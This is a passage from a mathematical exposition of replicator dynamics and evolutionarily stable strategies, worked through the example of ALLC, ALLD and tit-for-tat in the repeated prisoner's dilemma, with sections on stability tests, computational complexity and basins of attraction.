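Because copying is perfect, absent strategies stay absent. If x_i = 0, the right-hand side of the equation is 0, so x_i remains 0. Dividing the equation by x_i shows that the logarithm of x_i changes at the rate (Ax)_i − xᵀAx. This rate is bounded, so the share of a strategy that is present can shrink towards zero but can't reach it in finite time. The shares continue to sum to 1 because the right-hand sides add up to xᵀAx − xᵀAx = 0.

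**Adding a constant to a column changes nothing.** If every entry in column j goes up by c, every strategy's gain goes up by cx_j, and so does the average. The difference between them stays the same. It is convenient to subtract the diagonal entry from each column, which turns the running matrix into this:

| Early growth rate of a few | among ALLC | among ALLD | among TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0 | −1 | 0 |
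| ALLD | 2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| TFT | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Each entry is now a_ij − a_jj, the per-head growth rate of a small group playing i in a population that otherwise plays j. For example, a small group of defectors among unconditional cooperators grows at a rate of 2, while a small group of TFT players among defectors declines slowly, at a rate of 0.1. The table no longer shows how much each population earns, since ALLD and TFT both get 0 against themselves, although they earn 1 and 3. Adding a constant to a row, however, changes the dynamics because it shifts one strategy's payoff relative to the others, as TFT's complexity cost does.

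**The ratio of two shares grows at the difference of their gains:**

d(x_i/x_j)/dt = (x_i/x_j)[(Ax)_i − (Ax)_j].

This follows from subtracting the growth rate of log x_j from that of log x_i, which cancels the population average. For example, TFT earns 0.9x_D more than ALLC in any population, because the two differ only in their payoffs against defectors. The ratio of TFT to ALLC players therefore rises as long as any defectors remain, even while both strategies are declining relative to ALLD.

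### Games with two strategies

With two strategies, one number describes the population. Let x be the share of strategy 1. Its gain exceeds the average by (1 − x) times its lead over strategy 2, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(Ax)_1 − (Ax)_2].

Subtracting the diagonal leaves only two payoffs, a and b, which are the growth rates of strategies 1 and 2 when each is rare. The bracket in the replicator equation becomes a(1 − x) − bx, and the signs of a and b determine the outcome.

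| Signs | Outcome | Example (strategy 1, strategy 2) | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 ≥ b, not both zero | Dominance: strategy 1 takes over | ALLD, ALLC | 2 | −1 |
| both positive | Coexistence: a stable mix | Dove, Hawk | 1 | 1 |
| both negative | Bistability: the starting mix decides | TFT, ALLD | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| both zero | Neutrality: every mix persists | TFT, ALLC | 0 | 0 |

If a ≤ 0 ≤ b, strategy 2 takes over. When a and b have the same sign, the two strategies have equal payoffs at x = a/(a + b).

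No two strategies in the running example coexist, so this example comes from the textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics*. Doves share food and Hawks grab it. A Dove earns 2 from another Dove and 1 from a Hawk, while a Hawk earns 3 from a Dove and nothing from another Hawk. Each type earns more than the other when it is rare, and the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), where x is the fraction of Doves. A population that starts with 60% Doves falls to about 56% after one unit of time, one that starts with 40% rises to about 44%, and both approach 50%.

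### Tit-for-tat against defectors

Let x now be the share of TFT in a population where everyone else plays ALLD. The gains are

TFT: 3x + 0.9(1 − x)

ALLD: 1.4x + 1(1 − x).

TFT's payoff exceeds ALLD's by 1.6x − 0.1(1 − x) = 1.7x − 0.1, which is zero at the invasion threshold, x* = 0.1/1.7 ≈ 0.059. At x = 0.05, TFT earns 1.005 and ALLD earns 1.020, so TFT dies out. At x = 0.07, TFT earns 1.047 and ALLD earns 1.028, so TFT takes over.

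Against a defector, a TFT player gets 9 points per game, one less than a defector would. Against another TFT player it gets 30, which is 16 more than a defector would. One game with another TFT player therefore makes up for 16 games with defectors, so the two strategies earn the same average payoff at a threshold of one TFT player in 17.

Near the threshold, neither strategy has much of an advantage, so change is slow. Starting from 7%, TFT takes about 20 units of time to reach half of the population, then fewer than four more to reach 99%.

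To get the general formula, replace the numbers with the expressions they came from. ALLD's lead among defectors is P − [(1 − δ)S + δP] = (1 − δ)(P − S). TFT's lead among TFT players is R − [(1 − δ)T + δP] = δ(R − P) − (1 − δ)(T − R). The threshold is the first lead divided by the sum of the two:

x* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [(1 − δ)(P − S) + δ(R − P) − (1 − δ)(T − R)].

The formula applies only if TFT scores higher than ALLD against TFT players, which requires δ > (T − R)/(T − P). If δ is lower, ALLD scores higher even against TFT players and takes over from any mixed starting population. With the payoffs in the running example, δ must exceed 0.5, and the formula simplifies to x* = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

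| δ | Expected rounds | x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.059 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.027 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 |

The threshold falls fastest when games are short. Increasing the expected number of rounds from two to five lowers it from 1 to 0.14. In longer games, doubling the expected number roughly halves it. Above δ = 0.6, TFT wins from more than half of all starting mixes.

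Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, works through a similar case with different payoffs. Each player can pay 5 dollars to give the other 15, and the game lasts m rounds on average. TFT against ALLD is bistable if m > 3/2, and the threshold is 1/(2(m − 1)). With ten rounds, the threshold is 1/18, close to the 1/17 of the running example.

The general formula also shows which payoffs are worth changing. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) derives the threshold for the same two strategies and finds that punishing defectors by lowering T has sharply diminishing returns. Such punishment can push the threshold towards zero but never to it. In the running example, cutting T from 5 to 3, where exploiting a cooperator earns no more than cooperating, lowers x* only from 0.059 to 0.053. Raising S from 0 to 0.5 lowers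 it to 0.030. At these payoffs, compensating the victims of defection helps TFT far more than punishing the defectors, because TFT is held back when rare by the point it loses in each first round. Raising S to equal P would remove that loss and reduce the threshold to zero.

Repetition explains how TFT can persist once it is common, but a positive threshold, however low, makes it hard to explain how cooperation began and became common. At δ = 0.9, fifty TFT players in a population of a thousand would die out, and so would a single one. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* starts from this problem.

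### Finding rest points and testing them

With more than two strategies, a formula for the whole path is rarely available, so the usual first step is to look for rest points. At a rest point z, every strategy that is present earns the population average. We can therefore find rest points by choosing which strategies are present, setting the other shares to zero, and solving the equations that make the chosen strategies' gains equal. A solution counts if it gives each chosen strategy a positive share. Finding all the rest points means repeating this for every possible choice of strategies, of which there are seven for three strategies and 2ⁿ − 1 for n strategies.

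A population with only one strategy is always at rest. For each larger set of strategies, Sigmund notes, there is typically either one rest point with all of them present or none. In the running example, the rest points are the three single-strategy populations, the mix of 16/17 ALLD and 1/17 TFT, and, atypically, every mix of ALLC and TFT, because those two always earn the same when there are no defectors. No mix of just ALLC and ALLD is a rest point, since ALLD always earns more. No mix of all three strategies is one either, since TFT earns more than ALLC whenever defectors are present. When no rest point contains every strategy, Sigmund reports, every path that starts with all strategies present approaches the boundary, the set of states in which at least one strategy is missing.

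To find out whether a rest point is stable, disturb it slightly and see whether the disturbance grows. The Jacobian J does this for all small disturbances at once. Its entry J_ij is the derivative of dx_i/dt with respect to x_j:

J_ij = x_i[a_ij − (Ax)_j − (Aᵀx)_j], plus (Ax)_i − xᵀAx if i = j.

The eigenvalues of J are the growth rates of disturbances in particular directions. If all of them have negative real parts, the rest point is asymptotically stable: after a small disturbance, the population stays nearby and eventually returns. If any has a positive real part, the rest point is unstable. If the largest real part is zero, the Jacobian doesn't determine stability.

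If strategy i is absent, x_i = 0, so every entry in row i of the Jacobian vanishes except the diagonal one, (Az)_i − zᵀAz, which is therefore an eigenvalue. It equals the payoff to a rare newcomer playing strategy i minus the population's average payoff. The newcomer can enter if this difference is positive and dies out if it is negative.

In a population with only one strategy, these eigenvalues are the off-diagonal entries in that strategy's column of the adjusted matrix:

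| Rest point | Eigenvalues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All ALLC | 2 (ALLD), 0 (TFT) | Unstable |
| All ALLD | −1 (ALLC), −0.1 (TFT) | Asymptotically stable |
| All TFT | 0 (ALLC), −1.6 (ALLD) | Undecided |
| 16/17 ALLD, 1/17 TFT | −0.85 (ALLC), 0.094 (within the mix) | Unstable |

At the mixed rest point of ALLD and TFT, ALLC would earn 0.18 while the other two earn 1.02, so ALLC can't invade. But the rest point is unstable, because a small deviation in the balance between ALLD and TFT grows at a rate of 0.094, the derivative of x(1 − x)(1.7x − 0.1) at x*.

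The full Jacobian J has one extra eigenvalue, −zᵀAz, which belongs to disturbances that change the sum of the shares. Such disturbances can't happen in a real population. The extra eigenvalue is negative and doesn't affect the stability result when the average payoff is positive, but when the average payoff is negative, a program that includes it will report stable populations as unstable. Taylor and Jonker remove it by choosing any strategy, subtracting its column of J from every other column, and then deleting its row and column.

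### How rest points relate to Nash equilibria

A population state, including a mixed one, is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy, present or absent, would earn more than the population average. In terms of eigenvalues, it is a rest point at which no absent strategy has a positive one. Several results link these equilibria to the dynamics, and game theorists call them the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Hofbauer and Sigmund state four parts:

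1. **Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.** No strategy earns more than the average, so none that is present can earn less, or the average would be lower. All strategies in use therefore earn the same.
2. **Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.** A strict equilibrium must consist of a single strategy, because in a mix each component would do as well as the mix itself. Every other strategy then earns less than the resident and has a negative eigenvalue.
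3. **If a path starts with every strategy present and settles at a single state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.** Otherwise some strategy would earn more than the average by at least a fixed amount throughout the surrounding area. Its share would grow exponentially there, so the population couldn't settle.
4. **Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.** If it weren't, a tiny share of some better-paid strategy would grow until the population had left the area.

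The converses of all four statements are false. For example, the all-ALLC population is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. The even mix of Hawks and Doves is asymptotically stable, but it isn't a strict Nash equilibrium because both types earn the same payoff there.

The endless, error-free game without discounting is a counterexample to the converses of the last two parts. TFT and ALLD both earn 1 against ALLD, so a population of defectors is a Nash equilibrium. But TFT earns 3 against TFT, while ALLD earns 1, so TFT's share x follows dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x). This is positive for every mix, so TFT takes over from any starting share above zero. The all-ALLD equilibrium is therefore unstable, and no path that starts with both strategies leads to it.

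The third part applies only to paths that settle, and in some games the shares cycle instead. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that all four parts hold even when imitation isn't exactly proportional, as long as a strategy with a higher gain always has a higher per-head growth rate.

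## Testing whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable

No rare newcomer can invade a population whose strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium. TFT is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, because ALLC earns just as much in a population of TFT players. A newcomer that ties with the residents in this way may still spread once some of its encounters are with its own kind. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must therefore also earn more against such a newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. This test requires only the payoff matrix, not a solution to the replicator equation.

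### The two conditions

Suppose everyone plays p, and a small share ε of the population then switches to a different strategy q. Either one may be a mixed strategy, which means that a player picks ALLC, ALLD or TFT at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each game. Write pᵀAq for what p earns on average against q. Everyone now meets p with chance 1 − ε and q with chance ε, so the residents' lead over the mutants is

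(1 − ε)(pᵀAp − qᵀAp) + ε(pᵀAq − qᵀAq).

The strategy p is an ESS if, for every other q, this lead is positive whenever ε is small enough. For tiny ε the first bracket decides the sign, unless it is zero. That gives two conditions, which Hofbauer and Sigmund name as follows:

1. Equilibrium condition: qᵀAp ≤ pᵀAp. No mutant earns more against the resident than the resident does.
2. Stability condition: if qᵀAp = pᵀAp, then qᵀAq < pᵀAq. A mutant that ties against the resident does worse against its own kind than the resident does.

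Maynard Smith and Price defined an ESS by these two conditions, and Taylor and Jonker introduced the equivalent version with ε.

How small ε must be can depend on the mutant. When TFT players enter a population of ALLD, the residents earn more than the mutants until ε reaches the invasion threshold of 0.059. From the residents' side, this threshold is usually called the invasion barrier. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (2022) notes that in two-player games every ESS has a single barrier that holds against all mutants. For ALLD that barrier is 0.059, because no other mutant has a lower invasion threshold than pure TFT.

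### A procedure for a finite matrix

The test starts with the diagonal of the payoff matrix. If a strategy's diagonal entry is larger than every other entry in its column, the strategy is a strict Nash equilibrium and therefore an ESS. If another entry in the column is larger, the strategy fails the equilibrium condition.

If the diagonal entry ties for the highest, look at each tied rival. The resident must earn more against the rival than the rival earns against itself. With only two strategies, that completes the test. With three or more, two rivals that each fail alone may succeed as a mixture. Ganzfried (2018), in *Optimization-Based Algorithm for Evolutionarily Stable Strategies against Pure Mutations*, gives this example:

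| Payoff for | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 |

B and C each earn 2 against A, the same as A earns against itself. B and C each earn nothing against themselves, while A earns 1 against either, so A resists invasion by B or C alone. But a mutant that plays B half the time and C half the time earns 2 against both A and itself, while A earns only 1 against the mutant. When these mutants make up a tenth of the population, they earn an average of 2 and the residents earn 1.9.

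The previous section's method for finding rest points also gives the mixed candidates. Discard any at which an absent strategy would earn more. What remains satisfies the equilibrium condition, and every q that uses only the strategies present in p (its support) ties with p. To apply the stability condition to all of these mutants at once, let z = q − p be the change in shares. The entries of z sum to zero, and zᵀAp = 0 because of the tie, so

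pᵀAq − qᵀAq = −zᵀAq = −zᵀA(p + z) = −zᵀAz.

The candidate therefore passes if zᵀAz < 0 for every nonzero change z within the support. Taylor and Jonker credit this test to Haigh's *Game theory and evolution* (1975). Replacing the last entry of z with minus the sum of the others leaves a quadratic expression in one fewer variable. This expression is negative for all nonzero values exactly when its symmetric matrix has only negative eigenvalues.

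With two strategies, z is (t, −t) and zᵀAz = t²(a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂). For the Doves and Hawks of the previous section, this expression equals t²(2 − 1 − 3 + 0) = −2t², so the even mix is an ESS.

If an absent strategy ties with the mix, z may include that strategy too, but only as an increase, since its share can't fall below zero. Taylor and Jonker call an ESS regular if no absent strategy ties with it. They argue that modellers can always assume regularity, because payoffs are only estimates and almost any small change in them removes the ties. This argument is weak for repeated games. ALLC and TFT tie because they behave identically towards each other, so no change in T, R, P, S or δ will break the tie.

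### Applying the test to the running example

| Population | Payoffs against the residents | Stability condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ALLC | ALLD 5, ALLC 3, TFT 3 | Not reached | Not an equilibrium |
| All ALLD | ALLD 1, TFT 0.9, ALLC 0 | Not needed | ESS |
| All TFT | TFT 3, ALLC 3, ALLD 1.4 | TFT and ALLC both earn 3 against ALLC | Neutrally stable |
| 16/17 ALLD, 1/17 TFT | ALLD 1.02, TFT 1.02, ALLC 0.18 | zᵀAz = 1.7t² | Not an ESS |

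The only other candidates are mixes of ALLC and TFT. For these, zᵀAz = 0, so none is an ESS either, and ALLD is the only ESS in the running example.

TFT ties with ALLC in both conditions. A strategy is neutrally stable if it meets the equilibrium condition and no tied mutant does better against copies of itself than the resident does against the mutant, though some may do equally well. Rare mutants can't beat a neutrally stable strategy, but selection doesn't remove all of them. Conitzer (2018) proves more generally, in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, that if two strategies are exact duplicates, as ALLC and TFT are among cooperators, no ESS can use either of them.

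Hofbauer and Sigmund also describe a test for whole sets of strategies. Every member of what they call an ES set must be an equilibrium. If an outsider does as well against a member as the member does against itself, the member must do better against the outsider than the outsider does against itself. ALLC does as well as TFT against TFT, and no worse than TFT against ALLC, so any ES set containing TFT would also have to contain ALLC. Since ALLC isn't an equilibrium, no ES set contains TFT.

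TFT can withstand a much larger invasion by ALLD than ALLD can by TFT, even though only ALLD is an ESS. TFT spreads through a population of defectors once it exceeds one player in 17, so ALLD mutants must exceed 16 in 17 to take over a TFT population. The ESS definition only requires a strategy to resist mutants below some threshold frequency, which can be very small. TFT is not an ESS because of other cooperative strategies, which do it no direct harm.

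The result also depends on details of the matrix. In the endless game without discounting, TFT can invade a population of defectors, so ALLD fails the stability condition and the three-strategy game has no ESS. With a complexity cost of 0.1 per round, TFT earns 2.9 against itself but ALLC earns 3 against TFT, so TFT is no longer an equilibrium. If WSLS were added to the running example, it would fail at the first step, because ALLD earns 3.11 against WSLS, while WSLS earns 3 against itself.

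### Why an ESS attracts nearby populations

Every ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, even though the ESS definition doesn't involve growth. Taylor and Jonker proved this for regular ESSs. *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, 1979) then gave a short proof that doesn't require regularity.

Let x = (1 − ε)p + εq be the disturbed population. If p is an ESS, then pᵀAx > qᵀAx. Multiplying both sides by ε and adding (1 − ε)pᵀAx to each gives

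pᵀAx > xᵀAx.

An ESS, in other words, earns more than the population average in every nearby population. Now consider the function

P(x) = x₁^p₁ · x₂^p₂ · … · xₙ^pₙ,

or ∏xᵢ^pᵢ for short. Its logarithm is the sum of the terms pᵢ log xᵢ. Under the replicator equation each log xᵢ changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx, so log P changes at the rate

Σ pᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx] = pᵀAx − xᵀAx,

which is positive near an ESS. P has its highest value at x = p and nowhere else. The population is therefore always climbing a hill with p at the top, and if it starts close enough it must end there. Mathematicians call a function that only rises (or only falls) along every path a Lyapunov function.

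For the even mix of Hawks and Doves, P is the square root of x(1 − x). If a population starts with 60% Doves, P is 0.490. One unit of time later, 56% are Doves and P is 0.496, and it continues to rise toward 0.5. For an ESS with a single strategy, P is that strategy's share.

Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, found that part of the original proof didn't work when p leaves out some strategies, and supplied a complete proof. Zeeman also showed that an ESS that uses every strategy attracts the whole interior (all populations in which every strategy is present), so such a game can't have a second attractor.

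The same function settles what the eigenvalues left undecided about TFT. For an all-TFT population, P is x_T, and

dx_T/dt = x_T x_D(1.6 − 2.7x_C − 1.7x_D).

The right-hand side can't be negative while TFT players make up more than about 41% of the population, so a population that starts near all-TFT stays near it. But if the disturbance adds only ALLC players, x_D is zero and nothing changes, so the population doesn't return to all-TFT. The all-TFT population is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable.

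All of this assumes that the population changes continuously. If whole generations reproduce at once, the population changes in jumps and may overshoot the equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker give a three-strategy game, close to rock-paper-scissors, in which an ESS with equal shares of each strategy is unstable for this reason. Simulating the replicator equation with large time steps can produce the same effect.

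### Stable without being an ESS

The converse is false: a population can return from every small disturbance without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker showed this with the matrix

| Payoff for | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Strategy 2 | 5 | α | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Setting the three gains equal gives the rest point

p = (17 − 2α, 11, 8 + α)/(36 − α),

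which has three positive shares if α lies between −8 and 8.5. For Haigh's test, put z₃ = −z₁ − z₂ and multiply out:

zᵀAz = −(z₁ − z₂)² + αz₂².

If α is negative, this expression is negative for every nonzero z, so p is an ESS. If α is zero or more, the expression is zero or positive for a mutant that raises the shares of strategies 1 and 2 equally at the expense of 3, so p is not an ESS.

We can test dynamic stability with the Jacobian. Its two relevant eigenvalues add up to 9(α − 3)/(36 − α), and their product is positive, so both have negative real parts exactly when α < 3.

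| α | ESS? | Behaviour near the rest point |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to 0 | Yes | Returns |
| 0 to 3, including 0 | No | Returns |
| 3 | No | Circles without approaching or leaving |
| 3 to 8.5 | No | Moves away |

Taylor and Jonker explain the gap by following a mutant group at α = 1. The rest point is then p = (15, 11, 9)/35, where everyone earns 86/35 ≈ 2.46. If a share ε of the population switches to the mix (18, 17, 0)/35, the original group earns 2.46 − 0.22ε on average and the mutant group earns 2.46 − 0.19ε. The mutants earn more, so p is not an ESS.

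But the mutant group contains two kinds of player, and in encounters with the mutants, a strategy-2 player earns 3.06 while a strategy-1 player earns 1.51. Strategy 2 therefore spreads faster, and the group loses the 18:17 ratio that gave it its advantage. The population shifts towards strategy 2 and begins to circle the rest point. By the calculation above, each circuit takes about six units of time and reduces the population's distance from the rest point to roughly a fifth of what it was.

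The logarithm of P changes at the rate −zᵀAz, which for α = 1 is (z₁ − z₂)² − z₂². This rate is negative in some directions, so P falls during part of each turn and rises during the rest. The ESS definition requires P to rise in every direction, but the population returns as long as P rises more than it falls over a whole turn.

A stable rest point that isn't an ESS may also attract fewer populations than an ESS would. Zeeman gives a game with payoff rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). Equal shares of the three strategies form a stable rest point but not an ESS, while strategy 1 alone is a strict equilibrium and hence an ESS. Some populations that start with all three strategies end at equal shares, and others end with only strategy 1. If equal shares were an ESS, all of these populations would end there.

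Taylor and Jonker then inferred that for α just above 3 the population would settle into a stable limit cycle around the rest point. Zeeman corrected this by showing that the paths are already closed loops at α = 3, and that for α between 3 and 4 every path that starts away from the rest point spirals outwards to the boundary. More generally, no replicator equation with three strategies has a limit cycle.

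### Mixed strategies and mixed populations

"Half Hawk, half Dove" can describe two different populations. In one, half of the animals always play Hawk and half always play Dove. In the other, every animal plays Hawk half of the time. An observer could tell them apart only by following the same animal through several fights.

The replicator equation for the shares of pure strategies describes only populations in which each individual plays a pure strategy. Hofbauer and Sigmund extend it to populations whose members play mixed strategies by treating each mixed strategy as a separate type, whose offspring or imitators use the same probabilities. The payoff of type p against type q is pᵀAq, and the equation is otherwise unchanged.

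This changes the outcome of the α = 1 example. Let every resident play the mixed strategy (15, 11, 9)/35 and every mutant play (18, 17, 0)/35. Both earn 2.457 against residents. Against mutants, the mutants earn 2.264 and the residents 2.242. If x is the mutants' share, it follows

dx/dt = 0.022x²(1 − x),

and the mutants take over. They do so very slowly, needing about 2,300 units of time to go from 1% to 2%. Every mutant now carries both strategies in the same proportion, so the success of strategy 2 also benefits strategy 1 and the mixture can't fall apart.

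Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that a strategy p is an ESS exactly when the population's average strategy returns to p after a small disturbance, whatever mixed types the population contains, as long as some combination of them averages to p. The ESS test is therefore the right one if individuals can randomise. If each individual can play only one pure strategy, asymptotic stability is enough, and Zeeman considers it the better description of resistance to mutation.

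Taylor and Jonker expected biologists to go on using the ESS anyway, partly because it requires no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth. That advantage is smaller than it looked in 1978. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, Ross Cressman later showed that all smooth dynamics in which higher gains bring higher growth have the same linear approximation near a rest point, apart from speed. The choice of test makes no difference in the running example, since ALLD passes both and TFT fails both.

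### How hard it is to find an ESS

The whole test can be written out on one page for a game with three strategies. When there are many strategies, it is difficult both to find the candidates and to rule out every possible mutant for each one. Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has an ESS is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The more familiar class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given payoff is in NP, because a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. An ESS is harder to check because one must also show that no mutant can invade. The class Σ₂ᵖ covers such problems, in which some choice must work against every reply. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class. Even checking whether a single given strategy is an ESS is hard in general, and Avramopoulos (2018) proved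 in *On the computational complexity of evolution* that it remains hard when the two players always receive equal payoffs.

Much of this difficulty comes from ties. Haigh's test requires only eigenvalues, which computers find quickly, if no absent strategy ties with the candidate. When some do tie, the test has to cover every combination in which their shares increase. Conitzer notes that deciding whether a regular ESS exists is only NP-complete, and that the structure of games found in practice may make the problem easier still.

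The standard method, support enumeration, checks all 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of strategies in a game with n strategies. That is 1,023 sets for ten strategies and over a million for twenty. In *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games*, Ganzfried (2025) explains that it is enough to find one equilibrium per set in two-player games, because a set that supports several equilibria supports no ESS. His program for the harder three-player case took an average of 15 seconds on a laptop to search a game with eight strategies. Two quick checks settled most of the 1,482 equilibria, as 109 passed because they were strict and 1,167 failed against single-strategy mutants. The other 206 needed the full test.

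Finding one ESS is often much quicker than finding them all. Ganzfried's 2018 paper gives the chance that a random two-player game has an ESS with just one strategy. This chance is 70% for games with three strategies and never falls below 63%, so a search that starts with the smallest sets of strategies will usually succeed early. The search has to check every set only if the goal is to find every ESS or to show that none exists.

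Enumerating supports becomes impractical in games with several moves, because a strategy must specify a response to every situation. A prisoner's dilemma of three fixed rounds has 128 strategies that differ in how they respond to the partner, which gives 2¹²⁸ − 1 possible supports. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, December 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids this enumeration by working with sequences of moves. The algorithm finds an equilibrium, searches for the tied mutant that does best against it, and then looks for another equilibrium as far as possible from those already found.

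Ganzfried tested the program on a model of cancer cells that receive a noisy signal about the strength of a therapy and respond in one of three ways. The program found seven equilibria, three of them ESSs, in 0.287 seconds. The largest random games had five signals and six responses, which makes 7,776 strategies. Half of these games took 21 seconds or less, but a few slow ones raised the average to 165 seconds. The program found an average of about twelve equilibria and one ESS per game, and it found no ESS in more than half of the games.

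The algorithm doesn't test mutants within a distance of 0.01 of the candidate, and where equilibria form a continuous range, it can return only a sample of them. Ganzfried added slight noise to the random payoffs to make such ranges less common, but repeated prisoner's dilemmas have many of them, such as the mixes of ALLC and TFT. A game of uncertain length also has infinitely many strategies, and when all of them are allowed, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS. Both methods need a finite list of strategies, which a modeller has to choose, and any ESS they find is an ESS only relative to that list.

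## How ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat compete

ALLD is the only ESS in the running example, yet most populations that start with all three strategies end up with no defectors. A triangle can represent every possible mix of the three strategies, and a path through it shows how a population changes from any starting mix.

### Reading the triangle

Each point in the triangle represents a population state, meaning the shares of ALLC, ALLD and TFT. A corner represents a population with only one strategy, and an edge represents mixes of the two strategies at its ends. A strategy's share is the point's distance from the edge opposite that strategy's corner, divided by the triangle's height. With TFT at the top, a population with 30% TFT lies 30% of the way up. The center represents equal shares of all three strategies.

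```
                    TFT
                    / \
                   /   \
                  /     \    keeps ALLD out
                 /       \
                /         o  x_C = 0.44
               /           \
              /             \    lets ALLD in
             /               \
         M  o - - - - - - - - o  L
           /                   \
      ALLD --------------------- ALLC
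```

Published diagrams add arrows to show the direction of change. They usually mark a stable rest point with a filled circle and an unstable one with an open circle, as *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) does. Open circles also mark saddles, which attract populations from some directions and repel them in others.

According to *Game Dynamics and Social Learning*, games with two strategies have only four kinds of phase portrait, but games with three have about a hundred. In *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2018) use a method that works for any three-strategy game. They start with the edges of the triangle, draw the lines along which two strategies earn the same payoff, and check whether those lines cross inside the triangle. They then look up the result in a catalogue of known phase portraits.

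### The edges

Each edge of the triangle represents populations with only two of the strategies. On the bottom edge, ALLD takes over from ALLC. The left edge, between ALLD and TFT, is bistable, with the threshold at M, where one player in 17 uses TFT. TFT takes over if its initial share is above that threshold, and ALLD takes over if it is below. On the right edge, ALLC and TFT players all earn 3, so every point is a rest point.

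The right edge is where cooperation can last, so what matters is how its mixes respond to a few defectors. A defector there earns 5 from each ALLC player and 1.4 from each TFT player. Its lead over the others is

5x_C + 1.4(1 − x_C) − 3 = 3.6x_C − 1.6,

which is negative only while x_C is below 1.6/3.6 ≈ 0.44. Up to that point, TFT players protect the unconditional cooperators among them. Beyond it, defectors find enough victims to spread.

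### Where mixed populations go

Inside the triangle, which contains no rest points, the path of a mixed population has an exact formula. Let u = x_T/x_C and v = x_D/x_C. Each ratio grows at the difference between the two strategies' gains, so

du/dt = 0.9u x_D and dv/dt = v(2x_C + x_D − 1.6x_T).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves

dv/du = (2 + v − 1.6u)/(0.9u), with the solution v = 16u − 2 + Ku^(10/9).

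The constant K depends on the starting mix and keeps its value along the whole path. Since u only rises, the last term eventually outweighs the others. If K is positive, defectors take over. If it is negative, they die out. The border between the two basins of attraction is therefore K = 0, which works out as

x_T = (1 + x_C)/17.

This border is a straight line from M, at 5.9% TFT, to the point L on the right edge, where 11.1% play TFT and the rest ALLC. The cooperative side covers 84% of the triangle's area. For other continuation probabilities above one half, the border is x_T = x*(1 + x_C), where x* is TFT's invasion threshold against ALLD alone. The border moves up as games get shorter and reaches the TFT corner at δ = 0.5. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* has a similar result for a related game, where every mixed population ends in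 defection below a critical discount factor.

Populations can cross the line where ALLC and ALLD earn the same, so that line is not this border. On it, ALLC and ALLD are momentarily growing at the same rate, but TFT may be growing faster than both, and its growth will soon make their earnings unequal. Malik mistakes this line for the border in a game where helping costs c and gives the partner b. For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, Malik's formula puts the border at 33% TFT, but the replicator equation puts it at 5.6%.

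On the cooperative side, populations end up as mixes of TFT and ALLC, and the exact mix depends on where they started. This agrees with Hirshleifer and Martinez Coll (1988), who argued against Axelrod's account in *What Strategies Can Support the Evolutionary Emergence of Cooperation?* on the grounds that TFT doesn't approach 100% of the population.

### Drift along the edge

Under the replicator equation, a population on the right edge stays where it is, but if something shifts it along the edge, it does not move back. In a finite population, chance alone changes the balance between TFT and ALLC. García and Traulsen describe how defection can return when ALLC becomes common by chance and a few defectors then invade.

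The formula for the paths gives the size of the invasion. In the table, a tiny share of defectors enters a population on the right edge.

| ALLC share at the start | Highest share of ALLD | ALLC share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | No growth | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.39 |
| 0.60 | 21% | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 79% | 0.01 |
| Above 0.89 | 100% | 0 |

Cooperation can still recover after the population passes 0.44. Between 0.44 and 0.89, defectors exploit the ALLC players until few are left, TFT replaces those players, and the defectors then die out. The population ends up with more TFT than before, which protects it better against defectors. In the fourth row, defectors reach almost four-fifths of the population before dying out. They take over permanently only if drift has carried the population past L, leaving too few TFT players to recover. In a small population, cooperation may also fail because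 a few chance events when defectors are most common could eliminate TFT.

### Charging tit-for-tat a small cost

Suppose now that playing TFT costs 0.09 per round, 3% of what a cooperator earns. Subtracting the cost from TFT's row, and then the diagonal entry from each column, gives these growth rates for small groups of newcomers:

| Early growth rate of a few | among ALLC | among ALLD | among TFT |
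|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0 | −1 | 0.09 |
| ALLD | 2 | 0 | −1.51 |
| TFT | −0.09 | −0.19 | 0 |

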